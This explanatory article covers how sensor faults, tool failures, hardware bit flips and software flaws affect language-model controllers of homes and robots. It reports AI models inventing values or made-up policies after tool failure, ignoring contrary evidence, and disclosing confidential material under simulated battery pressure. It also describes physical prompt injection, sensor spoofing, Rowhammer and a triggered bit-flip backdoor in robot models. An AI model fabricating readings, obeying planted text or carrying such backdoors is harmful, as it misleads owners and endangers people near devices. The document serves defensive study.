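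Dropout means that the data stop arriving. Software has to put something in the gap. If it puts in zero, the model receives a plausible temperature that calls for a lot of heat. If it repeats the last reading, the dropout looks like a stuck value. An error message is safer, but a language model may still make up a reading.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) measured how often language models invent information when a tool fails. Each of the 1,024 test items required the model to call a tool that returned nothing usable. In 14.1 percent of responses, the model either stated a value that the result could not support or declined while citing an invented policy or limitation. Adding a sentence to the prompt that required the model to declare the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering cut the figure to 0.87 percent. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited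 specified what a model should do when a tool fails. The tests used internal business systems rather than thermometers, but the same sentence would be easy to add to a home controller's prompt.

### Testing a reading against a prediction

Engineers had to deal with unreliable sensors long before language models existed. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of an adaptive Kalman filter, a program that combines sensors and gives less weight to those whose measurements seem more uncertain. Such an estimator keeps a current estimate and a measure of how uncertain it is. Before each new reading arrives, it predicts what the reading should be, which makes a simple test possible:

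> Score = v² ÷ S

Here v is the gap between the reading and the prediction, and S is the variance, or average squared size, of that gap when everything works. If the errors follow a bell curve, a healthy sensor produces a score above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so an estimator with a 95 percent threshold rejects any reading that scores above that.

Suppose S is 0.25 for the home controller, with 0.09 from uncertainty in the prediction and 0.16 from sensor noise. The typical gap between the prediction and the reading is then half a degree, and any gap of more than about 0.98 degrees fails the test. If the prediction is 19 degrees and the reading is 5, v is −14 and the score is 196 ÷ 0.25, or 784, so the estimator discards the reading and can raise an alarm.

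Now suppose the room stays at 19 degrees while the sensor drifts upwards by 0.1 degrees per step. The first gap between the reading and the estimate is 0.1 degrees, which scores 0.01 ÷ 0.25, or 0.04, and passes easily. The estimator then moves its estimate towards the reading by 36 percent of the gap (0.09 ÷ 0.25). As the sensor drifts, the estimate follows it, and apart from random noise, the gap levels off at 0.28 degrees, which scores 0.31. After 50 steps the sensor is five degrees wrong and the test has raised no alarm about the drift.

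Adding up the gaps works better, because positive and negative gaps from a healthy sensor tend to cancel out while those from a drifting one accumulate. At the same 95 percent level, the total in this example would stand out after 16 readings, when the sensor is 1.6 degrees off. If the drift were ten times slower, it would take about 1,250 readings, by which time the error would be about 12.5 degrees. The slower drift leads to a larger error because the estimator has more time to treat it as a real change in the room.

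The test can raise false alarms. At one reading a minute, a 5 percent false-alarm rate means about 72 a day, so designers often raise the threshold or wait for several bad readings in a row. The test can also miss a stuck value until the temperature should have changed. If the heater has been on for half an hour and the predicted temperature has risen by two degrees, a reading that hasn't changed fails the test.

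A language model can make this comparison roughly, and can also use evidence the estimator lacks, such as a user's remark that the window is open. But it applies no fixed variance or threshold, so an engineer cannot calculate how large an error must be before the model will detect it. The two methods can work together if the estimator tests each reading and the driver adds the result to the text the model receives.

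### Several sensors and shared causes

A second thermometer makes drift much easier to detect. If each thermometer has a noise variance of 0.16, the difference between their readings has a variance of 0.32, and a difference of more than about 1.1 degrees fails the 95 percent test, however slowly the drift developed. But with only two sensors, the controller cannot tell which one is wrong.

With three sensors, a system can outvote one bad reading by taking the median, or middle value. If the sensors read 18.9, 19.1 and 5.0 degrees, the median is 18.9, while the average is 14.3. One bad sensor can shift the average by any amount, but the median stays close to the true temperature as long as the other two sensors are sound.

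Suppose again that each sensor has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, that a failed sensor is equally likely to read low or high, and that the owner replaces failed sensors once a year. The median goes badly wrong only if at least two sensors fail in the same direction in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of this is about 0.06 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for a single sensor.

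The median of three sensors is less reliable when their failures are not independent. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three sensors, the chance that the median is wrong rises to about 0.25 percent, and most of that comes from the shared cause. For example, all three might use the same converter, which measures their signals against a reference voltage of 3.3 volts. If the reference falls to 3.0 volts, an 18-degree room produces three readings of about 24.8 degrees. Because the readings agree, voting does not detect the error. A shared driver can have the same effect, as can placing all three thermometers in the same patch of sunlight. A fourth identical sensor would not help in any of these cases.

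An automatic system with strong authority can cause a disaster if it relies on one sensor, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. False readings from that sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing later changed the software to compare the two sensors and stop MCAS from acting when they disagreed.

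### Whether language models notice

Most experiments with false data have used software tools instead of physical sensors, but in both cases the model has to determine whether to rely on a returned value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks, including travel booking and vehicle control. In most trials, one tool call returned either an explicit error, such as a timeout, or a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent.

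The models reported a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with explicit errors, but in only 58.8 percent of trials with plausible wrong values. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of the control trials, where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections may have been luck. Another model judged detection from what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as a miss. For a room at 18 degrees, a shift of 20 to 60 percent is an error of roughly 4 to 11 degrees, and smaller errors would presumably be harder to catch.

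Two obvious remedies failed in this experiment. Models that reason at length before acting noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often, on average, than ordinary models from the same family. Kraishan also added a prompt line asking one pair of models to check every result, which made no measurable difference. This is consistent with the success of the OK-or-FAILED sentence, because a model can mark a plainly unusable result as failed but would probably write OK for a false value that looks normal.

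*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also traces the harm to the moment when the data arrive. In 6 to 26 percent of runs with a fault, the agent accepted the bad data when it first received them and ended by confidently asserting something it had never obtained. The type of fault mattered more than the model. A second model that checked structured tool outputs and sent corrections reduced these fabrications.

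Language models often fail to act on evidence that contradicts a false belief. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failed runs by general-purpose agents, 68 of which contained evidence of the mistake before its effects showed. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. A second, correct reading in the model's input may therefore not be enough to stop it from acting on a false one. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often agents catch their mistakes in time.

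*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the ability to notice when something in a home is wrong, which a home controller needs. Its 4,400 records describe device states and sensor readings in homes. Half are normal, and half contain a problem, such as a humidifier that runs while the measured humidity keeps falling. Some records are snapshots of 62 devices, and others are sequences of events.

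In the snapshots, GPT-5 detected 68.9 percent of the abnormal cases and raised false alarms in 5.5 percent of the normal ones. Sequences were harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91 percent of the abnormal ones but also flagged 78.2 percent of the normal ones. Even when models detected a problem, they often attributed it to the wrong device.

False alarms matter more in real homes than they do in these scores, because real homes are rarely in an abnormal state. If one snapshot in 1,000 were abnormal, GPT-5 at the same error rates would raise about 80 false alarms for every real problem it caught, and an owner would soon stop reading the alerts.

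The models in that test are now old, and newer ones are better at operating a home. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99 percent on a simulated household task with one set of control software and 92 percent with another. The task requires a model to check conditions, operate devices and confirm the effects as the environment changes, but it does not measure whether the model can spot a false reading.

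### Robots with stale data and a failing charger

*Alpha* (Joy, 2026) compared a small language model, Llama 3, with a fixed script under the same faults, using a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. When the arm received old position data, the block appeared 2.5 centimetres from its true place, but the gripper could tolerate the error. When an offset simulated a badly calibrated camera or an error in the robot's coordinates, every attempt failed. Across all the tests of sensor and mechanical faults, the model and the script succeeded in the same 33 of 60 attempts. The model's general knowledge gave it no advantage here, although the experiment covered only one task and one small model.

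The same problem is messier in physical robots. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI testing company Andon Labs, gave language models control of a wheeled robot with a camera and a lidar in an office. The models chose simple actions, such as driving, taking a photo or returning to the charger, to complete tasks related to delivering butter. Each model tried every task five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent, while people who operated the robot with the same tools averaged 95 percent.

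One task in effect tested how the models handled stale data. The robot's map showed where a person had been sitting, but the person had moved. The robot had to notice through its camera that nobody was there, and then ask or keep looking. All six models failed on every attempt, while the human operators always succeeded.

A real hardware fault occurred during early development, when the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was running down. After two failed attempts to dock, the model in control, Claude Sonnet 3.5, reported that the battery was at 19 percent and not charging, and recommended that someone check the dock's power and look for obstacles. But the instruction to dock kept arriving, and after about 20 attempts the model was producing pages of jokes, song lyrics and invented error messages, one of which read "SYSTEM HAS ACHIEVED CONSCIOUSNESS AND CHOSEN CHAOS".

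The episode fits the pattern in Kraishan's results because the dock returned an explicit error and the model recognised it. The diagnosis was sensible, but none of the model's available actions could fix the dock, and nothing in the software stopped the retries. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

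The team later faked the fault, simulating a low battery and a broken charger, to put pressure on models. They offered a repair in exchange for confidential information from an office. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a photo of an open laptop, although it may not have recognised the document on the screen as confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text but described where the laptop was. These examples do not establish that the simulated low battery caused the disclosures, but they suggest that designers should consider false battery and charger readings as a possible way to manipulate a model, as well as a cause of bad driving.

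### Spoofing by light, sound and radio

An attacker can produce false readings without touching the device, because sensors respond to physical signals that outsiders can imitate or disturb. Strong light can blind a camera, and a projector can add shapes that are not part of the scene. Radio interference can corrupt an image on its way from the camera to the processor. Ultrasound can disturb the motion sensor that some cameras use to correct for shaking, so the correction blurs the picture. A microphone can respond to ultrasound or a modulated laser as if someone had spoken.

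Satellite positioning is vulnerable because the real signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a receiver may calculate its position from stronger false ones. Feng and colleagues warn that the resulting error can lead to unsafe navigation or a collision if nothing else detects it. A sudden jump of 100 metres would fail a gap test, but a false position that moves slowly away from the true one resembles drift. To tell the difference, the robot needs readings that do not depend on the radio signal, such as those from its wheel sensors.

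Errors can also build up as a robot moves. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a disturbed picture changes the robot's action, the action changes what the camera sees, and the new picture influences the next action. An attack that would cause one wrong label in a photo-sorting program can send a robot further off course with each step.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, studied eight attacks on four VLAs, first in simulation and then on a real robot arm with two cameras and a microphone. The arm had to pick up a block and place it somewhere else. This table gives the number of successes in ten attempts on the real arm:

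| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Blinding by laser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour stripes from radio interference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Image cut by radio interference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour stripes from a laser | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drowned-out voice command | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
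| False voice command | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Without an attack, the four models succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts. Under the six camera attacks, they succeeded in 12 of 240. The failures included dropping objects, grasping the wrong ones, colliding with things and moving erratically. Lu and colleagues used the simulator to help choose the attack settings, so the results show what a prepared attacker can achieve but don't measure how often such attacks would work in an ordinary kitchen.

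The simulation predicted some of this but understated the effect on the stronger models. Under the strongest simulated projection attack, π0-fast still completed at least 94 percent of the tasks in two of the four task sets, but on the real arm it completed none. A manufacturer that tested only in simulation could easily conclude that this model was safe from projected images.

The study measured whether robots completed their tasks, not whether the models detected the attacks. A VLA of this kind produces movements and has no separate way to report that a picture looks wrong. A robot's success under attack is also not good evidence that its model detected the attack. In the simulation, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6 percent of one set of tasks with no instruction, because each scene in that set went with a particular instruction, which the model could infer from the picture. Lu and colleagues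 suspect that π0 and π0-fast may also have memorised which actions belong to which scenes. A robot that keeps acting from memory when its camera fails could injure someone who has since put a hand on the table.

Training on attacked images helped more against some attacks than others. Under a medium ultrasound attack in the simulation, it raised OpenVLA's success rate on one set of tasks from zero to 66.6 percent. When radio interference cut the images, the success rate on the same tasks rose only from 0.6 to 3.4 percent. The training lowered performance on clean images by about 3 percent on average. It also used the same six types of camera attack as the test, so the improvement may not extend to other types.

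Making a model ignore one disturbance can also remove information it needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) introduces a physical light attack called FLARE, and according to its subtitle, robustness to illumination can leave VLAs "blind to color". A model that has learned to ignore coloured light may have trouble with a task that depends on telling a red block from a green one.

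### Text in view as an instruction

Models that process both images and text can read words in a picture. This is useful for labels and road signs, but it also exposes the models to prompt injection, even when the camera is working perfectly.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 70 to 98 percent, across several tasks and models, for attacks that placed text in simulated environments. The attackers only had to put the text where the camera would see it, and needed no access to the model or to the user's requests.

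*Devil in the Lens* (2026) reports tests of 12 models that could run in wearable devices, with planted text at different distances and angles and in different light. Claude and GPT models followed the text less often than most others, but they remained vulnerable in several tasks. Size alone did not protect a model, since a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was among the more vulnerable. Planted text influenced navigation and safety judgements more than tasks such as eliciting biased or toxic language. This is a problem for robots, which may have to judge whether a path is safe many times an hour.

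On a phone, the text can be on the screen, and the owner may be unable to see it, as in the experiments by Zidong Zhang's team. People can see a sign in a room, but they may not realise that a robot will treat it as an order.

The usual tests for sensor faults do not help against this kind of attack, because the camera is healthy, the picture is recent, and the words really are on the wall. Adding two more cameras facing the same wall and taking a vote among the three would not help either, since all of them would show the same words.

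## Errors in the chip and memory that run the model

A language model can receive the correct temperature from a working sensor and still make a mistake because a hardware error has changed a number inside the model. The home controller might then send a validly formatted tool call for 27 degrees instead of 21. A hardware error that changes the output without raising an alarm is called a silent fault.

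### Weights and intermediate values

A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. While the device is off, the weights are in a file on a storage drive. When the software starts, it copies them into memory, usually only once. For each layer of the model in turn, the chip then fetches that layer's weights from memory, combines them with the layer's input, and writes the results back to memory as input for the next layer.

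A language model uses most of these intermediate values only briefly, but it reuses some of them. It first processes the whole prompt and saves part of the result in the key-value cache. It then produces its answer in small pieces and rereads the cache for each one.

The damage from an error depends on which bit changes. In float16, a common 16-bit number format, one bit gives the sign of a number, five set its size and ten hold its digits. Flipping the last digit bit of a weight of 0.04 changes it by about 0.00003, while flipping the highest size bit turns it into about 2,600. A layer adds up thousands of inputs, each multiplied by a weight, so one weight that large can dominate its sum and give the next layer a badly wrong input.

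If a result is too large for the number format, the chip records it as infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives a value called NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so NaN can spread through the rest of the calculation.

Some number formats limit the damage from a flipped bit. An 8-bit model stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a scale shared by a group of weights. As long as the scale is intact, a flipped bit changes a weight by at most about the size of the largest weight in its group. The bfloat16 format is riskier than float16 because it has eight exponent bits instead of five, and flipping the highest one turns 0.04 into a number with 38 digits.

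### Temporary and lasting errors

If a disturbance corrupts some weights on their way from memory to the chip, the copy in memory is still correct, so the next calculation uses the right numbers. An error while the model processes the prompt can last a little longer, because wrong values may enter the key-value cache and affect the whole answer.

An error while the weights are loading is more serious, because the wrong numbers stay in memory and every later calculation uses them until the software reloads the model. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) notes that common programs for running language models do not check the weights once they are in memory. The file on the drive remains correct, so an investigator who examined it after a restart would find nothing wrong.

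Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in three ordinary language models as the models worked on 13 sets of tasks. On a set of programming problems, the models solved an average of 42.4 percent with no bits flipped. They solved 40.2 percent with one bit flipped in an intermediate value during prompt processing, and 38.2 percent with one bit flipped in a weight, which stayed wrong for the rest of the answer.

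### Electromagnetic pulses and a robot arm

Horvath and colleagues tested both kinds of error on a real robot using fault injection, which deliberately causes errors in a chip or memory by physical or electrical disturbance. A small computer ran SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million weights, and controlled a hobby arm with six joints. The model had to pick up a red cube and put it in a transparent box, using images from two cameras. It planned 50 steps at a time, and the robot requested a new plan about every 0.6 seconds. The researchers aimed electromagnetic pulses at the computer, not at the cameras or the arm, so that any strange movement would come from the model's calculations.

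After each disturbed calculation, they ran the model again without a pulse, using the same images, joint positions and random numbers, and found the largest difference between the two plans for any joint at any step. They called a fault detected if the disturbed plan contained NaN, because the robot's software checks for NaN. Otherwise, they called it small if the difference was less than 10 degrees. They called a fault with a larger difference silent if the disturbed plan looked like an ordinary motion, with every joint staying within its limits and moving by no more than 10 degrees from one step to the next, and erratic if it did not. This meaning of "silent" is narrower than the usual one, since erratic plans raised no alarm either.

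The team also simulated the errors. The robot's computer encrypts its memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and a damaged block decrypts to random bytes. Each simulated error therefore replaced one block, or eight float16 numbers, with random values. The table compares the simulations with the real pulses:

| Outcome | Pulse during prompt processing | Simulated error in the same stage | Corrupted model load | Simulated error in a stored weight |
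|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected (NaN) | 16.3% | 22.9% | 59% | 47.4% |
| Silent | 3.8% | 31.9% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Erratic | 0.3% | 2.6% | 33% | 35.4% |
| Small change | 13.5% | 42.6% | 8% | 16.6% |
| No change | 66.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

About two-thirds of the pulses during prompt processing had no effect on the plan. Silent faults occurred in 3.8 percent of all runs on this stage. In the team's first runs, which also covered the processing of camera images, silent faults typically changed the plan by 21 to 26 degrees, and never by more than 73 degrees.

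A few plans were much worse, differing from the fault-free plan by 119 to 359 degrees and moving several joints at once over most of their range. The arm carried them out in less than a second. The plan with the largest difference drove the shoulder joint into its mechanical stop. In another case, the arm rose suddenly and moved quickly towards a hand reaching into the box. The next correct plans brought the arm back within about two seconds, and nothing broke.

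To test lasting errors, the researchers disturbed 163 loads of the model. About 1 percent crashed and 17 percent (roughly 27) put wrong weights into memory. Of the loads with wrong weights, 59 percent produced NaN and 33 percent produced erratic plans, which differed from the correct ones by 106 to 192 degrees. The rest changed the plans by less than 6 degrees. The damage was tiny compared with the size of the model. One erratic load had two garbled blocks, in which 16 weights, all originally smaller than 0.05, had become values such as −7,756 and 3,672. This time no correct plans followed to bring the arm back, because every new plan came from the same damaged weights.

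The simulation predicted the results of corrupted loads quite well, especially given that the team classed each real load by the worst of eight plans. It was less accurate for pulses during prompt processing. Many of these pulses changed nothing, and the rest produced NaN more often than corrupting one random block would, probably because they garbled several blocks. Plans that changed by 100 degrees or more were less than half as common as in the simulation. A manufacturer could therefore use such simulations to learn what kinds of motion to expect, but they would give a poor estimate of how often a real pulse succeeds.

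The paper also found that such faults can weaken a language model's refusals of harmful requests.

In these experiments, the researchers had to open the device to reach the chip. They tested one robot task with a small model and a light arm. Someone who can open a factory robot can also loosen a bolt or cut a wire, so the attack is most useful to an attacker who wants to leave no trace. The results are also useful for understanding accidental memory errors. An error that garbled the same block would have the same effect, because the arm's response depends only on which numbers are wrong.

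### Rowhammer

An attacker can also flip bits with software alone. Memory cells store bits as small electric charges. If a program reads one row of cells very often, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been known in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended it to the memory of NVIDIA graphics cards, on which many AI models run, and the flipped bits reduced the accuracy of models by up to 80 percent.

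Three more attacks on graphics cards followed in 2026: GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, researchers tested 25 cards with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. Heise's *GPUBreach* reports that GPUBreach gives the attacker administrator control of the whole computer. GeForge can do the same only if the owner has switched off the IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of the main memory the graphics card can reach.

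These attacks flipped few bits, and NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory as the main defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later reported about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same model of card where GPUHammer had found 16 and GDDRHammer 758. Lin's team also gained administrator control of a card's host computer while error correction was on.

An attacker with that much control does not need the model, but must first be able to run a program on the same graphics card. This is possible in a data centre where customers take turns on one card, but less likely on a robot that runs only its maker's software. Small robot computers and phones also use a different type of memory. Horvath and colleagues cite earlier Rowhammer attacks on phones, so this type is not immune, but the new results for graphics cards do not directly apply to it.

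### Chosen bits and random bits

The effect of bit flips depends much more on which bits flip than on how many. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, using VLAs that store their weights in 8 bits. On one set of simulated tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 88 percent of attempts with no flipped bits and in 80 percent with 300 random flips. With three flips that the researchers chose by analysing a full copy of the model, it failed in all 50 attempts. On three other sets of tasks, between one and five chosen flips also made it fail every time.

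VLAs that refine a motion in several passes, as SmolVLA does, were harder to break, requiring about 100 to 300 chosen bit flips. One of these models used a real robot arm to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with no flips, 16 with 100 random flips, and none with 100 chosen flips.

The number format probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of the pulse experiments, in which one or two garbled blocks could ruin the plans of a model that also works in several passes. A float16 weight can grow from 0.05 to 7,756, but an 8-bit weight cannot. The tests also measured different things, and a robot may recover from one bad plan and still complete its task.

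Attackers can also choose bit flips that have little effect until a trigger appears. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 68 bits so that a VLA would fail when a particular object was in view. In one test, the simulated robot never completed its task when the trigger, a red mug, was present, but it succeeded in about 96 percent of attempts with a green mug. Across two VLAs and four sets of tasks, the attack worked in at least 90 percent of cases, while success in scenes without added objects fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. A factory test would miss such a change unless it happened to include the trigger object. Three months earlier, Gao and colleagues had tried and failed to build a hidden trigger because their flips also ruined the robot's normal behaviour.

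Both teams changed the weights in software, so neither showed that an attacker could flip those particular bits in real memory. At the rate Lin and colleagues measured on the card above, only about one bit in 75,000 is prone to flip, so three bits chosen in advance would almost never all be vulnerable. An attacker with many damaging bits to choose from would have better odds, and the increase from 16 flips per gigabyte to 114,000 makes this obstacle much smaller than it was in 2025.

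### Accidental bit errors

Bits also flip without an attacker. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists radiation, voltage noise and ageing parts among the causes, and notes that running a chip at a lower voltage to save power can make errors much more frequent. The affected model may produce incoherent text, drift off topic or stop altogether.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits while a graphics card ran six small language models. A single flip caused a crash or a changed answer in 21.7 percent of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6 percent. Crashes were more common than changed answers. A crash is easy to notice, but in a home controller it could leave a heater on at its last setting unless something else turns it off.

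Silent errors, in which the answer changes without a crash, came mostly from one bit position. For two of the three model families, flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number caused a silent error in almost a quarter of runs, compared with less than 1 percent for bits near the low end of the number. In one case, a flip changed a value of about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷.

Huang, Di and Li found smaller effects because they measured whether answers were correct, while Chai's team counted any change in the text. One flipped bit lowered the average score on a set of tasks by at most about 5 percentage points. Models with 8-bit or other whole-number weights recovered best, and those in bfloat16 recovered worst. Errors also sometimes made DeepSeek, a Chinese-made model, switch from English to Chinese in the middle of its work.

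All of these studies introduced errors deliberately, so they help to estimate q, the chance of a wrong action once a fault has occurred, but not p, the chance of the fault, in the formula for expected loss. A home controller that suffers one harmful flip in 20 years is much safer than one that suffers one every week, and neither study of accidental errors shows which rate is more realistic. The models were also small, with at most 8.5 billion weights in the main tests.

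### Checks for invalid numbers

The simplest defence is to check the output for NaN. In the robot experiment, this would have caught about 16 of the roughly 27 corrupted loads, but missed the nine or so that made the arm erratic, because those plans contained only ordinary numbers. The check is even less useful in an 8-bit model, where a weight with a flipped bit cannot itself become NaN. A limit on joint speed could stop many of the erratic plans, but the silent ones moved the arm smoothly.

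The robot also needs to respond sensibly when the check finds an error. The standard software stopped the task. For most of their tests, Horvath and colleagues changed it to discard the bad plan and continue with the previous one. That works for a temporary error. After a corrupted load, the next plan may contain NaN as well, and the old plan runs out after 50 steps.

### Error-correcting and encrypted memory

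Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data. The usual design can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Three or more flips can cause it to change the wrong bit, which produces a silent error. Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three across the four cards they tested. With error correction switched on, their attack crashed one card about once an hour, and they note that recovery in a data centre can take up to 20 minutes. The card did not stop immediately after detecting an error, and an attacker could use the corrupted data in the meantime.

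Error-correcting memory is still valuable against accidental errors, which mostly affect one bit at a time. However, Tom's Hardware notes that it reduces the available memory, slows the graphics card down and is not offered on all cards. Small robot computers often lack it, and a strong pulse may flip too many bits at once for it to repair.

Encryption alone does not fully protect a model against corrupted memory. The robot's computer encrypted everything in its memory, which stops a thief from reading the weights and makes it hard to change one chosen bit. But the encryption had no integrity protection, so the computer could not detect changed data. It decrypted a damaged block into random numbers and passed them to the model. Encryption can also make an accidental error worse, because one flipped bit in an encrypted block garbles all 16 bytes. In a float16 model without encryption, the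 same flip would alter one weight, often by a negligible amount.

### Hashing the weights

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or a region of memory, and changing even one bit gives a different fingerprint. A device can hash its weights and compare the result with a trusted value from the manufacturer. This would detect all the corrupted loads in the robot experiment and all 68 flips that made a VLA fail when it saw a red mug. The device has to hash the weights in memory, because the file on the drive may be correct even when the copy in memory is corrupted. If the software converts the weights to another number format while loading them, the manufacturer needs to compute the trusted value from the converted weights.

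The disadvantage is that each check takes time. If a small computer could hash 2 GB per second, checking SmolVLA's weights, which take up about 0.9 GB, would take 0.45 seconds, four times as long as the model takes to make a plan. Checking before every plan would make the robot far too slow. If the robot checked in the background every ten seconds, a damaged model could produce about 16 plans before the check detected the damage, and in the experiment one plan was enough to cause a lunge. A single check after loading, before the motors receive power, would take about half a second and catch errors that arise during loading. The background checks would then only have to detect bits that flip later.

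Checking only some of a model's weights is faster than checking all of them. Gao and colleagues simulated perfect protection for the 3.1 percent of OpenVLA's weights they had found most sensitive, then searched for new flips among the rest. The robot still succeeded in 60 percent of attempts with 100 chosen flips, whereas without protection three flips had been enough to keep it from succeeding at all. Protecting a random 3 percent helped little. The method also failed on a VLA that works in several passes, because the search found other damaging bits after 14 percent of the part that generates motions was protected. A manufacturer would have to repeat this analysis for every model it uses.

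Hashing the weights cannot detect a temporary error in a calculation, because the weights in memory don't change. To detect one, software has to check the calculation itself. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 2 and 3 by a weight of 4, which gives 8 and 12. These results should add up to the sum of the inputs times the weight, which is 5 × 4 = 20. If an error turns the 12 into 52, the results add up to 60 and the check fails. But if the stored weight has changed from 4 to 40, both sides come to 200 and the check passes, though hashing would detect the changed weight.

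Huang, Di and Li applied such sums to only the most sensitive layers. This prevented 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss from errors, with less than a third of the work of checking every layer. They also had a model generate the first piece of its answer twice and compare the two. This caught 82 percent of the harmful errors they tested and delayed the first piece by about 3 percent. A home controller could generate a whole tool call twice before acting on it, since the call is short and a room warms slowly. A robot arm that needs a new plan every 0.6 seconds has less time for this.

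## Flaws in drivers, firmware and radios

In a home controller, the model's commands pass through other software before they reach the lock, and anyone who controls that software can send the lock a command of their own. A burglar can therefore get in even if the thermometer works and the model is undamaged.

Software on a device runs with different levels of privilege. An ordinary app can use its own memory and whatever else the operating system allows. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can use all memory and hardware, and most drivers run as part of it. Linux, the operating system of many televisions and robots, gives full control to an account named root. Firmware runs before the kernel and loads it, so malicious firmware can change everything that starts afterwards. A flaw in one of these lower layers can remove the restrictions that designers placed on a language model running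 above it.

### What an intruder gains when a model runs the device

An intruder who takes over an old thermostat gains control of one heater. If a language model runs the controller, the intruder can still operate the heater without the model's help, and also gains the model's connections to systems outside the device.

Credentials are the easiest thing for an intruder to take from a controller. A controller that uses a cloud model, a wireless lock and the owner's calendar has to store a login token for each, which software sends in place of a password. An intruder with root access can copy the tokens and use them from another computer, and repairing the controller does not cancel the copies. If the lock accepts a token for 90 days and the manufacturer fixes the flaw ten days after the theft, the intruder can still open the door for up to 80 more days unless someone revokes the token.

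A model that answers spoken requests needs a microphone that is on all day, and many assistants also have a camera. An intruder can record from both, and can also replace the sound or pictures before they reach the model, which is easier than fooling the sensors with lasers or ultrasound.

Other equipment accepts the model's tool calls through the command channel. An intruder with root access can write a tool call in the right format and send it without running the model, so the model's training to refuse harmful requests has no effect. If the call opens a door, the log will probably show that the model opened it. The intruder can instead leave the model running and edit the standing instructions in its input. This may be more useful to a burglar, because the model can work out from the calendar when the family is away.

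Companies do not always know whether such a channel exists. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey of industrial plants by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of the AI systems in operation, 26 percent could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26 percent, respondents were unsure whether this was possible. The survey covered AI in general, so it does not show how many of these systems were language models.

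### A driver that exposes memory

Each program on a device has its own set of memory addresses. The processor translates them into physical locations using tables that only the kernel may change, so two programs can both use address 1,000 and reach different locations. This keeps a television's web browser from reading a password in another app's memory.

A driver sometimes has to share physical memory with an app, for example so that a video player can write pictures where the display hardware reads them. A safe driver checks that the app is requesting only video memory. If the driver grants any location an app requests, the app can read other programs' passwords and change the kernel's records, including those that determine which programs have root access.

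Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found a flaw of this kind in a Samsung television. *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) describes the experiment, which the security company Calif ran in partnership with OpenAI. The flaw was in a driver that was part of the software for a Novatek chip. Samsung had left the driver open to ordinary programs on the television, and the driver did not check which physical memory they requested.

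Calif's researchers had already broken into the television's browser, so Codex started with the ability to run commands under the browser's limited permissions. They also provided the source code for the matching family of firmware, a second computer for building programs, and a way around Samsung's block on unsigned programs. Their first prompt suggested looking at device drivers and publicly known vulnerabilities, but they did not identify a flaw or explain how to exploit one. Codex picked the driver, confirmed the flaw on a known piece of memory and eventually gained root access. At one point the television froze, and Phan writes that Codex would have gone off track if the researchers had not steered it back.

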